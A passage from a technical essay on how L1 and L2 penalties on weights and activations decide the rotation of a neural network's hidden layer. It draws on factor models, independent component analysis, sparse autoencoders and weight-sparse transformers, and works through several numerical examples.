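At t = 0, W₁ is the identity and the hidden axes match the input axes. At t = 45 degrees, W₂ is the identity and the hidden axes match the output axes. The two arrangements have the same total L1 penalty, but no signed permutation of the neurons turns one into the other. (If we also allow rescaling between the matrices, both penalties fall to 4.76 and remain equal.) Penalizing one matrix more heavily favors the arrangement in which that matrix is sparse.

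An L1 penalty on weights thus aligns a layer with the coordinates of its neighbours, and those coordinates may not be meaningful. Suppose two independent causes produce the data, but each input measures an equal mixture of both. The copying network still has its lowest loss when each neuron copies one input, so each neuron also represents a mixture of the causes. The neurons are perfectly aligned with the inputs but no easier to interpret than the inputs are.

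The coordinates connected to a transformer's residual stream include vocabulary entries and feed-forward neurons, where the nonlinearity fixes the basis. An L1 penalty on the matrices that read from and write to the stream favours orientations in which each token and each feed-forward neuron connects to few stream coordinates. The queries, keys and values in attention heads have no fixed basis, so the penalty has to align their bases and the stream's together.

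### Finding the sparse rotation in factor models

Statisticians have long faced the same ambiguity in factor models, which explain many observed variables by a few hidden factors. The vector of observed variables is Λf plus noise, where f holds the factors and each entry of the matrix Λ, called a loading, gives the effect of one factor on one variable. The factors correspond to the hidden layer and Λ to W₂, so an invertible matrix can mix the factors without changing the fit.

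Freyaldenhoven (2020), in *Identification Through Sparsity in Factor Models*, quotes well-known economics papers that for this reason warn against interpreting individual factors, but still interpret them. He shows that sparsity can justify the interpretation. His key assumption is that some factors are local, meaning they affect only some of the variables, as a shock to one industry affects only some firms. A mixture of two sparse loading vectors is usually less sparse than either of them, so the right rotation should be the one with the sparsest loading vectors.

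His method starts from the principal components, which recover the space that the loading vectors span but not the vectors themselves. It then searches this space for loading vectors of fixed length that minimize the sum of absolute loadings. Because the length is fixed, the L1 criterion doesn't shrink the vectors and serves only to choose the rotation. In one simulation with 207 variables, each of two factors affects 120 of them. The principal components show no visible sparsity, but the absolute sum has two local minima as the angle varies, and the loadings at these minima are close to the true ones. The two directions are not perpendicular, because the method also allows the factors to overlap.

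Freyaldenhoven proves that, for local factors, the true loadings have more zeros than any mixture of them. Counting zeros is impractical because estimation error turns exact zeros into small numbers and the search takes too much computation. He therefore uses the L1 criterion and proves that the true loading vector of each sufficiently local factor is a local minimum of it. When the data are estimated and the loadings are only approximately sparse, a local minimum still lies near the true loading vector, and the error in each loading shrinks like n^(−1/4) as the number of variables n grows.

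The L1 criterion requires more sparsity than counting zeros does. Suppose two factors have Gaussian loadings on the variables they affect. To identify one factor by counting zeros, we need at least two variables that the other factor affects and this one does not. With the L1 criterion, we need more than the order of √n such variables if there is no estimation error, and more than the order of n^(3/4) if there is, where n is the total number of variables. For n = 10,000, these thresholds are 100 and 1,000, ignoring constants.

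A factor that affects every variable cannot be identified this way. Its loadings contain no zeros, so adding some of a local factor's loadings to them cannot reduce the number of zeros. If all factors affect all variables, no rotation is sparse, but the L1 criterion still has a minimum. Freyaldenhoven therefore also proposes a test that counts the loadings below 1/log(n) in the sparsest rotation and compares the count with the number expected from dense Gaussian loadings. Similarly, if an L1 penalty selects an orientation in a neural network, that is not evidence that the data had a sparse structure.

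*Sparse Approximate Factor Estimation for High-Dimensional Covariance Matrices* (Daniele, Pohlmeier and Zagidullina, 2019) includes the L1 penalty in the estimation itself and states that the penalty identifies the loadings up to a signed permutation. The theorem above supports this for a typical loading matrix, but particular matrices can have further ties, as with the network that rotates its input by 45 degrees.

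A similar method works for principal component analysis. *A New Basis for Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (Chen and Rohe, 2021) first rotates the leading components to make them nearly sparse, then sets small entries to zero. The rotation does not change how much variance the components explain together. Since the L1 norm is not smooth at zero, the algorithm minimizes the L4/3 norm instead, which leads to varimax, which psychologists have used since 1958. Varimax favors loadings with large fourth powers at a fixed length, much as kurtosis does for activations. In Freyaldenhoven's simulations, L1 did better than such fourth-power criteria.

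### Rotating inputs is a different symmetry

Breaking rotational symmetry can reduce the amount of data a learner needs. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, studied problems in which only a few of many inputs matter. For logistic regression (a linear model for predicting yes-or-no labels) with an L1 penalty, the number of training examples needed grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant inputs. For any rotation-invariant learner, including logistic regression with an L2 penalty, it grows at least linearly in the worst case, even when a single input determines the label.

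Ng tested both penalties with 100 training examples and one relevant input. With the L1 penalty, the error stayed low even with 1,000 inputs. With the L2 penalty, the error quickly approached 50%, which is no better than guessing, as the number of inputs grew.

In these results, the rotation acts on the inputs. A learner is rotation-invariant in Ng's sense if rotating all training inputs and the test input by the same matrix Q leaves its prediction unchanged. In a network, this rotation replaces W₁ with W₁Qᵀ and mixes its columns, whereas rotating the hidden layer replaces W₁ with RW₁ and mixes its rows. An L1 penalty on W₁ breaks both symmetries, but other penalties break only one:

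- An L1 penalty on W₂ combined with an L2 penalty on W₁ privileges the hidden neurons and treats all input directions alike.
- A penalty on the sum of the lengths of W₁'s columns favours networks that ignore some inputs, but rotating the hidden layer does not change it.

The sample-size results therefore show that favouring coordinates can help when the relevant information lies along a few of them, but not whether features will align with hidden neurons.

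Li, Zhang and Arora's work on convolutional networks belongs to the same line. These early lower bounds say nothing once there are at least as many examples as inputs, because even a rotation-invariant method can then solve a noise-free linear problem exactly. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, show that noise preserves the gap. In their problem, the label is the first of d inputs plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², and the learner sees md examples. The expected error of any rotation-invariant learner, beyond the unavoidable noise, is at least

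((d − 1)/d) · σ²/(σ² + m)

With 1,000 inputs, noise variance 1 and 9,000 examples, this is about 0.1, compared with an error of 1 from always predicting zero. By contrast, an algorithm that makes larger updates to larger weights reaches an error of order σ² log(d)/(md), which is smaller by a factor of roughly d/log(d).

The proof uses the fact that a rotation-invariant learner has the same expected error on every rotated version of the problem, so its error on the sparse version equals its average error over all versions. That average cannot be lower than the average error of an ideal learner that starts with every direction equally likely, and that error can be calculated.

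This argument requires inputs whose distribution has no preferred direction. If the relevant input varies more than the others, principal component analysis can find it, even though that method is rotation-invariant. Warmuth and colleagues therefore also tested networks on real images of clothing, doubling the number of inputs by adding random pixels. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 85% to 71%. Accuracy stayed at 85% for a network in which each first-layer weight was the product of two trained numbers, which has an effect similar to an L1 penalty.

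Breaking the symmetry does not always help. In the same work, the optimizer Adagrad, which like Adam gives each weight its own step size, moved away from sparse solutions and fit the noise before the signal.

*Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to classification. A rotation-invariant method can recover the true weights if it is given the exact probability of each label and has more examples than inputs. If it is given only labels drawn with those probabilities, the randomness of the draw is enough to make it less accurate than a method that favours coordinates. With n examples and d inputs, of which s are relevant, rotation-invariant methods have an excess loss of at least order (d − 1)/n, while a simple method that favours coordinates achieves order s·log(d)/n. For 1,000 inputs of which five are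 relevant, the first quantity is about 29 times the second, ignoring constants.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI used sparse weights to make transformers easier to interpret in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained the transformers on Python code and set a hard limit on the number of nonzero weights, rather than using an L1 penalty. After every AdamW step, they zeroed all but the largest entries of each weight matrix. They tightened the limit gradually during training, until only about 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero in the sparsest models.

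The limit on nonzero weights is related to the L1 penalty, and the same rotations preserve both. A rotation that preserves the number of nonzero entries in every matrix must send each coordinate vector to a vector with one nonzero entry, so it is a signed permutation. Unlike an L1 penalty, the limit does not shrink the remaining weights. Gao and colleagues applied it to all matrices, including the token embeddings, so it also gives the residual stream a privileged basis. They mildly limited activations too, allowing 1 in 4 to be nonzero at the places where components read and write, so sparse weights were not the only influence on the basis.

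They then looked for the part of each model responsible for each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they froze as many neurons and other coordinates as possible at their average activations while keeping the loss on the task below a target. They called what remained a circuit and measured its size by the number of nonzero weights in it. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense models with the same overall loss. Some of this difference comes from the way size was measured, because almost every weight between the remaining neurons of a dense model is nonzero.

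The smallest circuits are easy to follow. In the quotation mark circuit, which has nine nonzero weights, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. In another circuit, a head measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would therefore dilute the average and cause mistakes, and the full model made those mistakes.

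Sparser weights also made the residual stream's activations sparser, as measured by kurtosis. One would expect this if features move towards single coordinates of the stream.

Sparse models trained with this method need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser worsens the loss. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. On harder tasks, many concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions.

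*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated the main results on simple English stories but found that the extracted circuits could behave very differently from the full model on inputs slightly unlike those used to find them. Some components also served different functions in the circuit than in the original model.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examine one weight at a time rather than extracting circuits. They set a nonzero weight in a feed-forward layer to zero and record where in a text the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a quotation mark". To test the rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies, which should recover most of the lost performance, and then only where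 it does not, which should recover little. A rule can cover at most half of the text and must hold up on ten new samples.

By this standard, 15% of the nonzero weights in the model from Gao and colleagues were interpretable, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. These two models differ in many ways, including their training data. Two models from Drori allow a closer comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The share was 9.6% in the model with sparse weights and 1.5% in the one with dense weights. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights were interpretable.

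A weight in a feed-forward layer connects a neuron to a coordinate of the residual stream. In a dense model, the nonlinearity privileges individual neurons, but the architecture does little to privilege individual coordinates of the stream. Sparse weights privilege both, which may explain part of the gap. Another part may arise because the dense models spread computation across many weights, since few single weights in them had a large effect on the predictions. Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights failed the test. Passing it shows that a short rule captures when a weight matters, but doesn't show what the weight computes.

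## L1 penalties on activations

An L1 penalty on activations adds the term

λ · E[|h₁| + |h₂| + … + |h_k|]

to the loss, where k is the number of neurons in the layer and E denotes the average over the data. The weights enter only through the activations they produce. Rotating the layer replaces h with Rh. Unless R is a signed permutation, this raises the absolute sum for some vectors and lowers it for others, and the rotation with the lowest penalty depends on which vectors are common in the data. Two networks with identical weights can therefore have different best rotations if their data differ. With an L1 penalty on weights this cannot happen, because the penalty is computed from the weights alone.

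### Two sources that are usually silent

The two-neuron copying network from earlier now receives two independent sources, s₁ and s₂, as inputs. Each source is 0 with probability 1 − p and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal probability. The hidden layer rotates the input by an angle t, and the output matrix rotates it back.

At t = 0, each neuron carries one source. The average absolute value of a source is p, so with λ = 1 the penalty is 2p.

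At 45 degrees, the neurons carry (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₂ − s₁)/√2. Since |x + y| + |x − y| = 2 max(|x|, |y|), their absolute values sum to √2 · max(|s₁|, |s₂|), which is √2 if at least one source is active and 0 otherwise. The probability that at least one is active is 1 − (1 − p)² = p(2 − p), so the penalty is √2 · p(2 − p).

For p = 0.1, the L1 penalty is 0.20 for the aligned layer and 0.27 for the mixed layer, so minimizing it aligns neurons with sources. For p = 1, the penalties are 2 and 1.41, so the penalty favors the mixed layer. The two are equal when 2 = √2(2 − p), which gives p = 2 − √2, or about 0.59.

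The switch occurs because mixing raises the L1 penalty on some inputs and lowers it on others. If only s₁ is active, the aligned layer has one active neuron with value 1, while the mixed layer has two with value 0.71 each. If both sources are active, the aligned layer has two active neurons with value 1, while the mixed layer has one with value 1.41 and the other is exactly zero. Mixing therefore increases the average penalty when the sources are rarely active together and reduces it when they usually are. At p = 1, exactly one of the two mixed neurons is active for every input, so the mixture is the sparser code.

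An L1 penalty on the weights of this network is 4 at 0 degrees and 5.66 at 45 degrees for every p. At p = 1, the weight penalty favors 0 degrees and the activation penalty favors 45 degrees, so the aligned layer has the lower total only if the coefficient on the weights is at least 0.35 times the coefficient on the activations. In the earlier example where each input measures an equal mixture of two independent causes, the weight penalty favors neurons that copy single inputs, while the activation penalty favors neurons that undo the mixing and carry single causes if the causes are active 10% of the time.

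Between the two orientations, the cost for angles from 0 to 45 degrees is

2p[cos t + (1 − p) sin t]

This curve rises from t = 0, peaks where tan t = 1 − p, and falls again towards 45 degrees. Both 0 and 45 degrees are therefore local minima for every p strictly between 0 and 1, though their relative depth changes with p. For p = 0.1 the peak is at 42 degrees, so a layer that starts at a random angle and rotates downhill ends up aligned (t = 0) about 93% of the time. For p = 0.9 the peak is at 5.7 degrees, and the layer ends up aligned about 13% of the time.

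The same problem appears in dictionary learning, which tries to recover patterns from data that combine them sparsely. Wang, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ₁-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning*, assume that the data are x = D\*s, where the columns of an invertible square matrix D\* are the true patterns. They seek the matrix D, with columns of length 1, that minimizes the average L1 norm of D⁻¹x. In the terms used here, D is W₂, D⁻¹ is W₁, and the network copies its input perfectly. They show that under certain conditions D\* is the only sharp local minimum, meaning the only one at which the cost rises at least in proportion to the distance moved in any direction, although it may not have the lowest cost overall.

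One of these conditions is that every source is sometimes exactly zero. Another is that sources never cancel, meaning that a weighted sum of them is zero only if every term is zero. Sources that take only the values ±1 violate this second condition, because s₁ − s₂ is zero whenever both are +1. This cancellation creates the competing sharp minimum at 45 degrees.

Suppose a source that is active takes a Gaussian value with variance 1 instead of ±1. Exact cancellation then has probability zero. When both sources are active, their joint distribution is the same in all directions, so only the inputs with a single active source distinguish one angle from another. The cost is

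1.60 · p[p + (1 − p)(cos t + sin t)]

which is lowest at t = 0 for every p below 1. At 45 degrees there is now a peak. Two kinds of source that are active equally often can therefore lead to different rotations, depending on the values they take when active.

Practitioners typically run a dictionary learning algorithm from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest loss. The wrong dictionary can have the lowest loss, so Wang and colleagues propose perturbing each result slightly to test whether its minimum is sharp.

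### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers independent sources from linear mixtures, such as the voices of several speakers from several microphones. *Blind Signal Separation in the Presence of Gaussian Noise* (Belkin, Rademacher and Voss, 2013) describes a common two-step method. The first step is whitening, a linear transformation that makes the coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1. If the sources also have variance 1, the whitened data are a rotation of the sources, and the second step is to find that rotation. Variances and correlations cannot identify it, because they stay the same under every rotation of the whitened data. An L2 weight penalty likewise cannot distinguish between rotations of a hidden layer.

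Finding the rotation requires some other property of the data, and Gaussian sources have none. Like the Gaussian prior on weights, independent Gaussian sources with equal variance have the same distribution after any rotation, so no amount of data can distinguish the original sources from rotated ones. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, proves that if the mixing is invertible and noiseless, and at most one source is Gaussian, then the data determine the sources except for their order, sign, scale and an added constant. For example, two sources that are always +1 or −1 produce data at the corners of a square, which show how far it has been rotated, while two Gaussian sources with equal variance produce a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation.

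Kurtosis turns this into a search procedure. Write κ for excess kurtosis, let the sources have variance 1, and let v be a vector of length 1. Then

κ(v₁s₁ + … + v_ks_k) = v₁⁴κ(s₁) + … + v_k⁴κ(s_k)

The fourth powers of v's coordinates sum to 1 if v lies along a single source and to less than 1 otherwise. Mixing two sources with equal excess kurtosis at 45 degrees halves their excess kurtosis. Belkin and colleagues note that the directions of sources with positive excess kurtosis, if any exist, are exactly the local maxima of κ, and those of sources with negative excess kurtosis are the local minima. Maximizing the absolute value of κ therefore finds both types. Gaussian noise doesn't affect this step because it adds nothing to the unnormalized fourth-order quantity behind κ, but it does disturb the whitening.

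An L1 activation penalty always favors a smaller average absolute value. At a fixed variance, this average is small if a variable is usually near zero and occasionally large. With the variance scaled to 1, the average is 0.32 for the ±1 sources with p = 0.1, 0.80 for a Gaussian, 0.87 for a uniform distribution and 1 for a source that is always ±1. Mixing many independent sources produces a variable that is closer to Gaussian, which raises the average for very sparse sources and lowers it for uniform ones. The penalty therefore tends to recover sources with positive excess kurtosis and to mix those with negative excess kurtosis.

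For two sources with the same distribution, the costs are:

| Sources | Excess kurtosis | L1 cost, aligned | L1 cost, 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 with p = 0.1 | 7 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| ±1 with p = 1/3 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| ±1 with p = 5/9 | −1.2 | 1.11 | 1.13 |
| ±1 with p = 0.8 | −1.75 | 1.60 | 1.36 |
| ±1 with p = 1 | −2 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| Uniform on [−1, 1] | −1.2 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian, variance 1 | 0 | 1.60 | 1.60 |

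The sign of the excess kurtosis only roughly predicts what the L1 penalty will do. For the ±1 sources, the excess kurtosis is 1/p − 3, which changes sign at p = 1/3, but the penalty switches from aligning neurons with the sources to mixing them at p = 0.59. The ±1 sources with p = 5/9 have the same kurtosis as the uniform sources, yet the penalty aligns neurons with the ±1 sources and mixes the uniform ones. At p = 1/3, the earlier example, the kurtosis matches a Gaussian's and so cannot identify the sources' rotation, although the L1 penalty still can.

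The rule can fail in the other direction too. Forré gives an example of a source that is nearly always ±1 but takes the values ±100 five times in a million. These rare values alone raise its excess kurtosis to about 451. For two such sources, the L1 penalty is 2.00 when they are aligned with the axes and 1.42 at 45 degrees, so minimizing it mixes them. Forré uses this source as a counterexample for a standard ICA algorithm based on log cosh, a smooth function similar to the absolute value. Textbooks recommend that algorithm for sources with positive excess kurtosis, but it does not keep these sources separated.

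The L1 penalty on Gaussian activations is the same under every rotation only if their variances are equal. Two independent Gaussians with standard deviations 2 and 1 have an L1 penalty of 2.39 in their own coordinates. After a 45-degree rotation, both neurons have a standard deviation of 1.58, and the penalty is 2.52. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the standard deviations. A rotation keeps the sum of the variances fixed, so the penalty is smallest when the variances are as unequal as possible, which happens along the principal directions. In the linear autoencoder of Kunin and colleagues, the L2 penalty leaves an arbitrary rotation O of the neurons undetermined. If the data are Gaussian, adding a very small L1 penalty on the activations gives the lowest loss to the solutions with one principal direction per neuron. The neurons then align with directions of high and low variance,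 which need not correspond to separate causes.

### Escaping the penalty by rescaling

These comparisons allowed the hidden layer to rotate but not to shrink. If we replace W₁ with cW₁ and W₂ with W₂/c for some c > 0, the output stays the same, but the activations and their L1 penalty are multiplied by c. We can therefore make the penalty as small as we like without losing accuracy. An objective that contains only the data loss and this penalty has no minimum in such a network, because a smaller c is always better. The same is true with a ReLU between the two matrices, since ReLU(ch) = c·ReLU(h).

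As c falls, the difference in penalty between rotations also shrinks toward zero. For the ±1 sources with p = 0.1, the aligned layer's penalty is lower than the mixed layer's by 0.07 at c = 1 but by only 0.0007 at c = 0.01. A mixed layer with c = 0.5 has a penalty of 0.13, which is less than that of an aligned layer with c = 1. An L1 activation penalty can therefore control the rotation reliably only if something else controls the scale.

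Interpretability researchers train sparse autoencoders on the activations of a language model to break them into features. These autoencoders usually have many more hidden neurons than inputs, and the original versions had an L1 penalty on the hidden activations. Multiplying those activations by a positive c below 1 and dividing the decoder W₂ by c lowers the penalty without making the activations sparser. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes this problem and the usual remedy, which is to hold every column of W₂ at length 1 so that W₂ can't be divided by c. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) treats a stricter constraint, in which the whole dictionary must be a rotation, and the algorithm projects back onto the set of rotations. Minimizing the L1 norm or maximizing the sum of fourth powers then favors sparse codes, since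 a change of scale can't improve either one.

Another option is to make the penalty insensitive to scale, for example by multiplying each activation by the norm of its decoder column. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) mentions scale-aware formulations as an alternative to fixing the norms. A limit on the number of active neurons is also insensitive to scale, because multiplying an activation by c doesn't change whether it is zero.

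Ordinary L2 weight decay also closes the escape. In the copying network, let W₁ = cR and W₂ = Rᵀ/c, and let A be the L1 activation cost at c = 1. With coefficients λ₂ for the squared weights and λ₁ for the activations, the total penalty is

λ₂(2c² + 2/c²) + λ₁cA

The L2 part is lowest at c = 1 and grows without limit as c approaches zero. It is the same for every rotation R, but A depends on R, so the best rotation at any fixed c is the one with the smallest A. The L1 penalty therefore sets the rotation, and the L2 penalty keeps the scale from collapsing. For p = 0.1 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, the best c is 0.99 when the layer is aligned (total 4.20) and 0.98 at 45 degrees (total 4.27). Even if λ₁ is a thousand times λ₂, the best c for the aligned layer falls only to about 0.27.

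Weight decay has to act on W₂ to limit the rescaling. If only W₁ decays, a smaller c reduces both penalties. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) combines sparse activations with an L2 penalty on both matrices. It notes that when the decoder columns have length 1, their squared entries sum to a constant, so the decoder penalty has no effect and only the encoder penalty is active. The same coefficient can therefore have different effects depending on whether the decoder is normalized.

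The L1 penalty shrinks activations at the expense of accuracy even when the decoder's scale is fixed. In an example from the work on gated sparse autoencoders, a sparse autoencoder has one feature, the correct output is 1, and the decoder weight is fixed at 1. With λ = 1, the network minimizes (1 − a)² + a over the activation a. The best value is a = 1/2, so the network reconstructs only half of the correct output even though it has found the right feature. Gating and thresholding reduce this bias. However, according to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, they do not guarantee that a sparse autoencoder finds the true features, because correlated inputs and alternative dictionaries with more features than dimensions can still leave several good solutions.

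### Data without a preferred direction

Even with its scale fixed, an L1 activation penalty cannot determine a rotation if the activations have the same distribution in every direction. In a linear layer, rotating such activations leaves their average L1 norm unchanged. Among independent sources, only identical Gaussians are distributed this way, but dependent sources can be too, such as the coordinates of points spread evenly around a circle.

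Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, study circular data in ReLU networks. Their basic model has n hidden neurons, each responding most strongly to inputs in one direction and not at all to inputs more than 90 degrees away. The preferred directions are evenly spaced, and the angle φ measures how far the whole arrangement is rotated. The network can reconstruct every point on the circle at any φ if the output weights rotate with the input weights. The smallest such arrangement that works has four neurons at right angles.

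Changing φ is equivalent to rotating the inputs, so this symmetry comes from the data, not the architecture. Because of the ReLU, the new representation is generally not a rotated copy of the old one. With four neurons, the representations of two perpendicular inputs have an inner product of 0 at φ = 0 and 1/2 at φ = 45 degrees. Comparing networks through such inner products can therefore show a difference between two networks that perform equally well.

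Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained autoencoders of this kind on two-dimensional Gaussian data with SGD and weight decay. When they added a small L1 penalty on the activations of 15 hidden neurons, to imitate the energy used by neural activity, all but four neurons became silent. Those four pointed in perpendicular directions, whose orientation differed from run to run. Without the penalty, at the same batch size, the neurons did not collapse onto a few directions. But training on one example at a time, also without the penalty, was noisy enough to align all 15 neurons with four perpendicular directions, which then kept drifting together.

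A calculation for inputs on the unit circle shows why the L1 penalty reduces the number of active neurons. Suppose n is even and at least 4, the preferred directions are evenly spaced, and each neuron's input and output weights have equal length. For perfect reconstruction, each weight vector must have squared length 4/n, so the squared weights in the two matrices sum to 8 for every n. The average total activation is 2√n/π, which rises from 1.27 for four neurons to 2.55 for sixteen. Weight decay sets the scale of the weights but penalizes all these solutions equally, so even a small L1 penalty gives the four-neuron solution the lowest loss.

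This average does not depend on the angle φ. If an input lies at an angle θ from the nearest preferred direction on one side, two of the four neurons are active, with activations cos θ and sin θ, and their sum varies between 1 and 1.41. Rotating the preferred directions together changes the penalty on each input, but every value of θ remains equally common. In an appendix, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that for data spread uniformly on the circle, the penalty does not determine φ, however many evenly spaced neurons there are. The proof also covers the Gaussian data, because the length of an input only scales its activations.

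The penalty can select an orientation if there are finitely many inputs. With four inputs at right angles and four neurons, the average cost is

cos φ + sin φ

for φ between 0 and 90 degrees. It is 1 when each input activates a single neuron and 1.41 when each activates two neurons equally. The best angles are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, so the penalty selects a discrete set of orientations rather than a single one. (The sum of squared activations in this network is 1 for every input and every φ, so an L2 penalty on the activations would not select any.) Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth state that larger numbers of evenly spaced inputs also give a discrete set of preferred angles.

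The L1 penalty depends less on the angle as the inputs fill the circle. For four neurons and N evenly spaced inputs, where N is a multiple of 4, the lowest penalty divided by the highest is cos(180°/N). The penalty at the best angle is 29% lower than at the worst for four inputs, 7.6% lower for eight and only 0.015% lower for 180. A finite dataset can therefore formally break the symmetry while the pressure toward the best angle is negligible compared with the noise in training.

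Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 autoencoders on 180 rotated copies of one image of a handwritten character, with weight decay and a weak L1 activation penalty. The hidden neurons came to respond to limited ranges of rotation angles and together roughly covered the circle. In networks with 15 active neurons, the reconstruction loss had no clear relation to the estimated φ (a correlation of 0.03). But the measured similarity between two networks' representations fell steadily as the difference between their values of φ grew (a correlation of −0.91).

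## When an L2 penalty does pick out coordinate axes

An L2 penalty leaves a hidden layer free to rotate only if three conditions hold. The matrices on either side must be full, with every entry a separate parameter. All neurons must share one penalty coefficient. Nothing may act on the neurons one at a time, such as a ReLU or a ban on negative activations. If any condition fails, the penalty can be lowest at particular orientations. That preference comes from the coefficients, the parameterization or the constraint, not from the squaring.

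### A different coefficient for each neuron

Take the linear autoencoder with two hidden neurons, and penalize the weights into and out of neuron i with its own coefficient λᵢ. Let d₁² and d₂² be the squared lengths of the encoder weights along the first two principal directions, with the decoder equal to the transposed encoder. If neuron 1 starts with the first direction and neuron 2 with the second, rotating the layer by an angle t gives a total penalty of

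2[λ₁d₁² + λ₂d₂² + (λ₂ − λ₁)(d₁² − d₂²) sin² t]

For λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 2, d₁² = 0.9 and d₂² = 0.5, the penalty is 3.8 at 0 degrees, 4.2 at 45 degrees and 4.6 at 90 degrees. The reconstruction is the same at every angle, so the best solution puts the stronger direction in the neuron with the lower coefficient. If the coefficients are equal, the last term is zero and the penalty is the same at every angle.

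Bao and colleagues use this dependence on the angle to analyze a layer of k neurons with increasing penalty coefficients. They assume that the principal directions have distinct variances and that the largest coefficient is below the smallest variance among the directions to be kept. Every local minimum is then global, and at each minimum every neuron encodes a single principal direction, in order of variance, with only its sign left undetermined. The unequal penalty therefore removes more symmetry than an L1 penalty, under which neurons can still be swapped.

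In practice, the alignment takes a long time. Rotating the layer doesn't affect the reconstruction, so only the product of two differences in the formula above drives the layer towards the correct rotation. Raising the coefficients helps only up to a point, because a direction disappears once its coefficient exceeds its variance. All k coefficients must stay below that limit, so the differences between them shrink as the layer gets wider.

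Bao and colleagues measure the problem by the condition number, the ratio of the steepest to the shallowest curvature at the minimum. The number of gradient descent steps grows roughly in proportion to it. Even with the best possible coefficients, it is at least

2(k − 1)(σ₁² − σₖ²) · Σ(σᵢ² − σₖ²) / (σ₁²σₖ²)

where the sum runs from i = 2 to k − 1. For data with singular values 20, 19, 18 and so on down to 1, this bound is about 103 for ten neurons and about 21,000 for nineteen.

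Experiments by Bao and colleagues show the same pattern. On images of handwritten digits, with 20 hidden neurons, the equal penalty never aligned the neurons with the principal directions. The unequal penalty did so slowly under gradient descent with momentum, and faster under Adam. On synthetic data with 1,000 inputs, wide layers did not come close to alignment within 50,000 passes through the data, even with Adam. This slow alignment is almost invisible in the training loss, because the network finds the right subspace quickly and then spends most of its time rotating within it. They obtained much faster alignment by adding a small rotation of the hidden layer to each update, which leaves the reconstruction loss unchanged.

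### Weights stored as products

The L2 penalty on two full matrices acts as a nuclear norm on their product, which has no preferred axes. If the factors multiply entry by entry instead, the result is an L1 penalty. For any two numbers u and v, (|u| − |v|)² is at least zero, so

(u² + v²)/2 ≥ |uv|

with equality when |u| = |v|. If we store every entry of a matrix W as a product of two trained numbers, an L2 penalty on those numbers therefore amounts to an L1 penalty on W.

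Hoff (2017), in *Lasso, fractional norm and structured sparse estimation using a Hadamard product parametrization*, proves that the two problems have the same lowest value, and that every local minimum in u and v gives a local minimum of the L1 problem. He uses this to compute the lasso (linear regression with an L1 penalty). With either u or v fixed, finding the best value of the other is an L2-penalized regression, so one can alternate between the two. On 100 simulated datasets, this method and two standard ones reached objective values within 0.001% of each other.

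Penalizing a weight has a different effect from penalizing its factors. Suppose a model has one weight w and the data loss is (w − c)². Adding the penalty w² gives a best weight of c/2, which is 0.75 for c = 1.5 and 0.25 for c = 0.5. Writing w as uv and adding (u² + v²)/2 instead gives a best weight of 1 for c = 1.5 and exactly 0 for c = 0.5.

The exact zero arises because the gradient of the data loss for u is proportional to v, and the gradient for v is proportional to u. When both are small, the data loss barely changes either, while decay keeps removing the same fraction of each. Near zero, the factors grow only if the slope of the data loss with respect to w is larger than the penalty coefficient. An L1 penalty lets a weight leave zero under the same condition.

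In *spred*, Ziyin and Wang (2023) extend the equivalence to general differentiable losses, including those of neural networks. They show that the local minima of the two problems match, so factoring the weights adds no new bad solutions. On a lasso problem with a known solution, gradient descent on the factors found that solution at every level of sparsity, whereas gradient descent applied directly to the L1 penalty never produced exact zeros.

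A diagonal linear network has this structure built in. It has one hidden neuron per input, with hᵢ = uᵢxᵢ and y = Σvᵢhᵢ, so the effective weight on input i is uᵢvᵢ. Rotating its hidden layer would require connections from each input to several neurons, and the network has no such connections. Compare it with a fully connected linear network that computes the same function:

| Effective weights | Half the L2 cost, full matrices | Half the L2 cost, diagonal network |
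|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| (3, 4) | 5 | 7 |

With full matrices and one output, the product W₂W₁ is a single row, and its nuclear norm is its length. In the diagonal network, weight decay instead penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the product's entries, so it favors functions that depend on few inputs. In a related earlier result by Warmuth and colleagues, a network with product weights ignored random pixels better than an ordinary network did.

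Factoring the weights also aligns fully connected hidden layers. If we store each entry of both matrices in the two-neuron copying network as a product of two parameters, half the L2 penalty is 4 when the hidden axes match the input axes and 5.66 when they are rotated by 45 degrees. The L1 penalty on the weights has the same values.

### Gains in normalization layers

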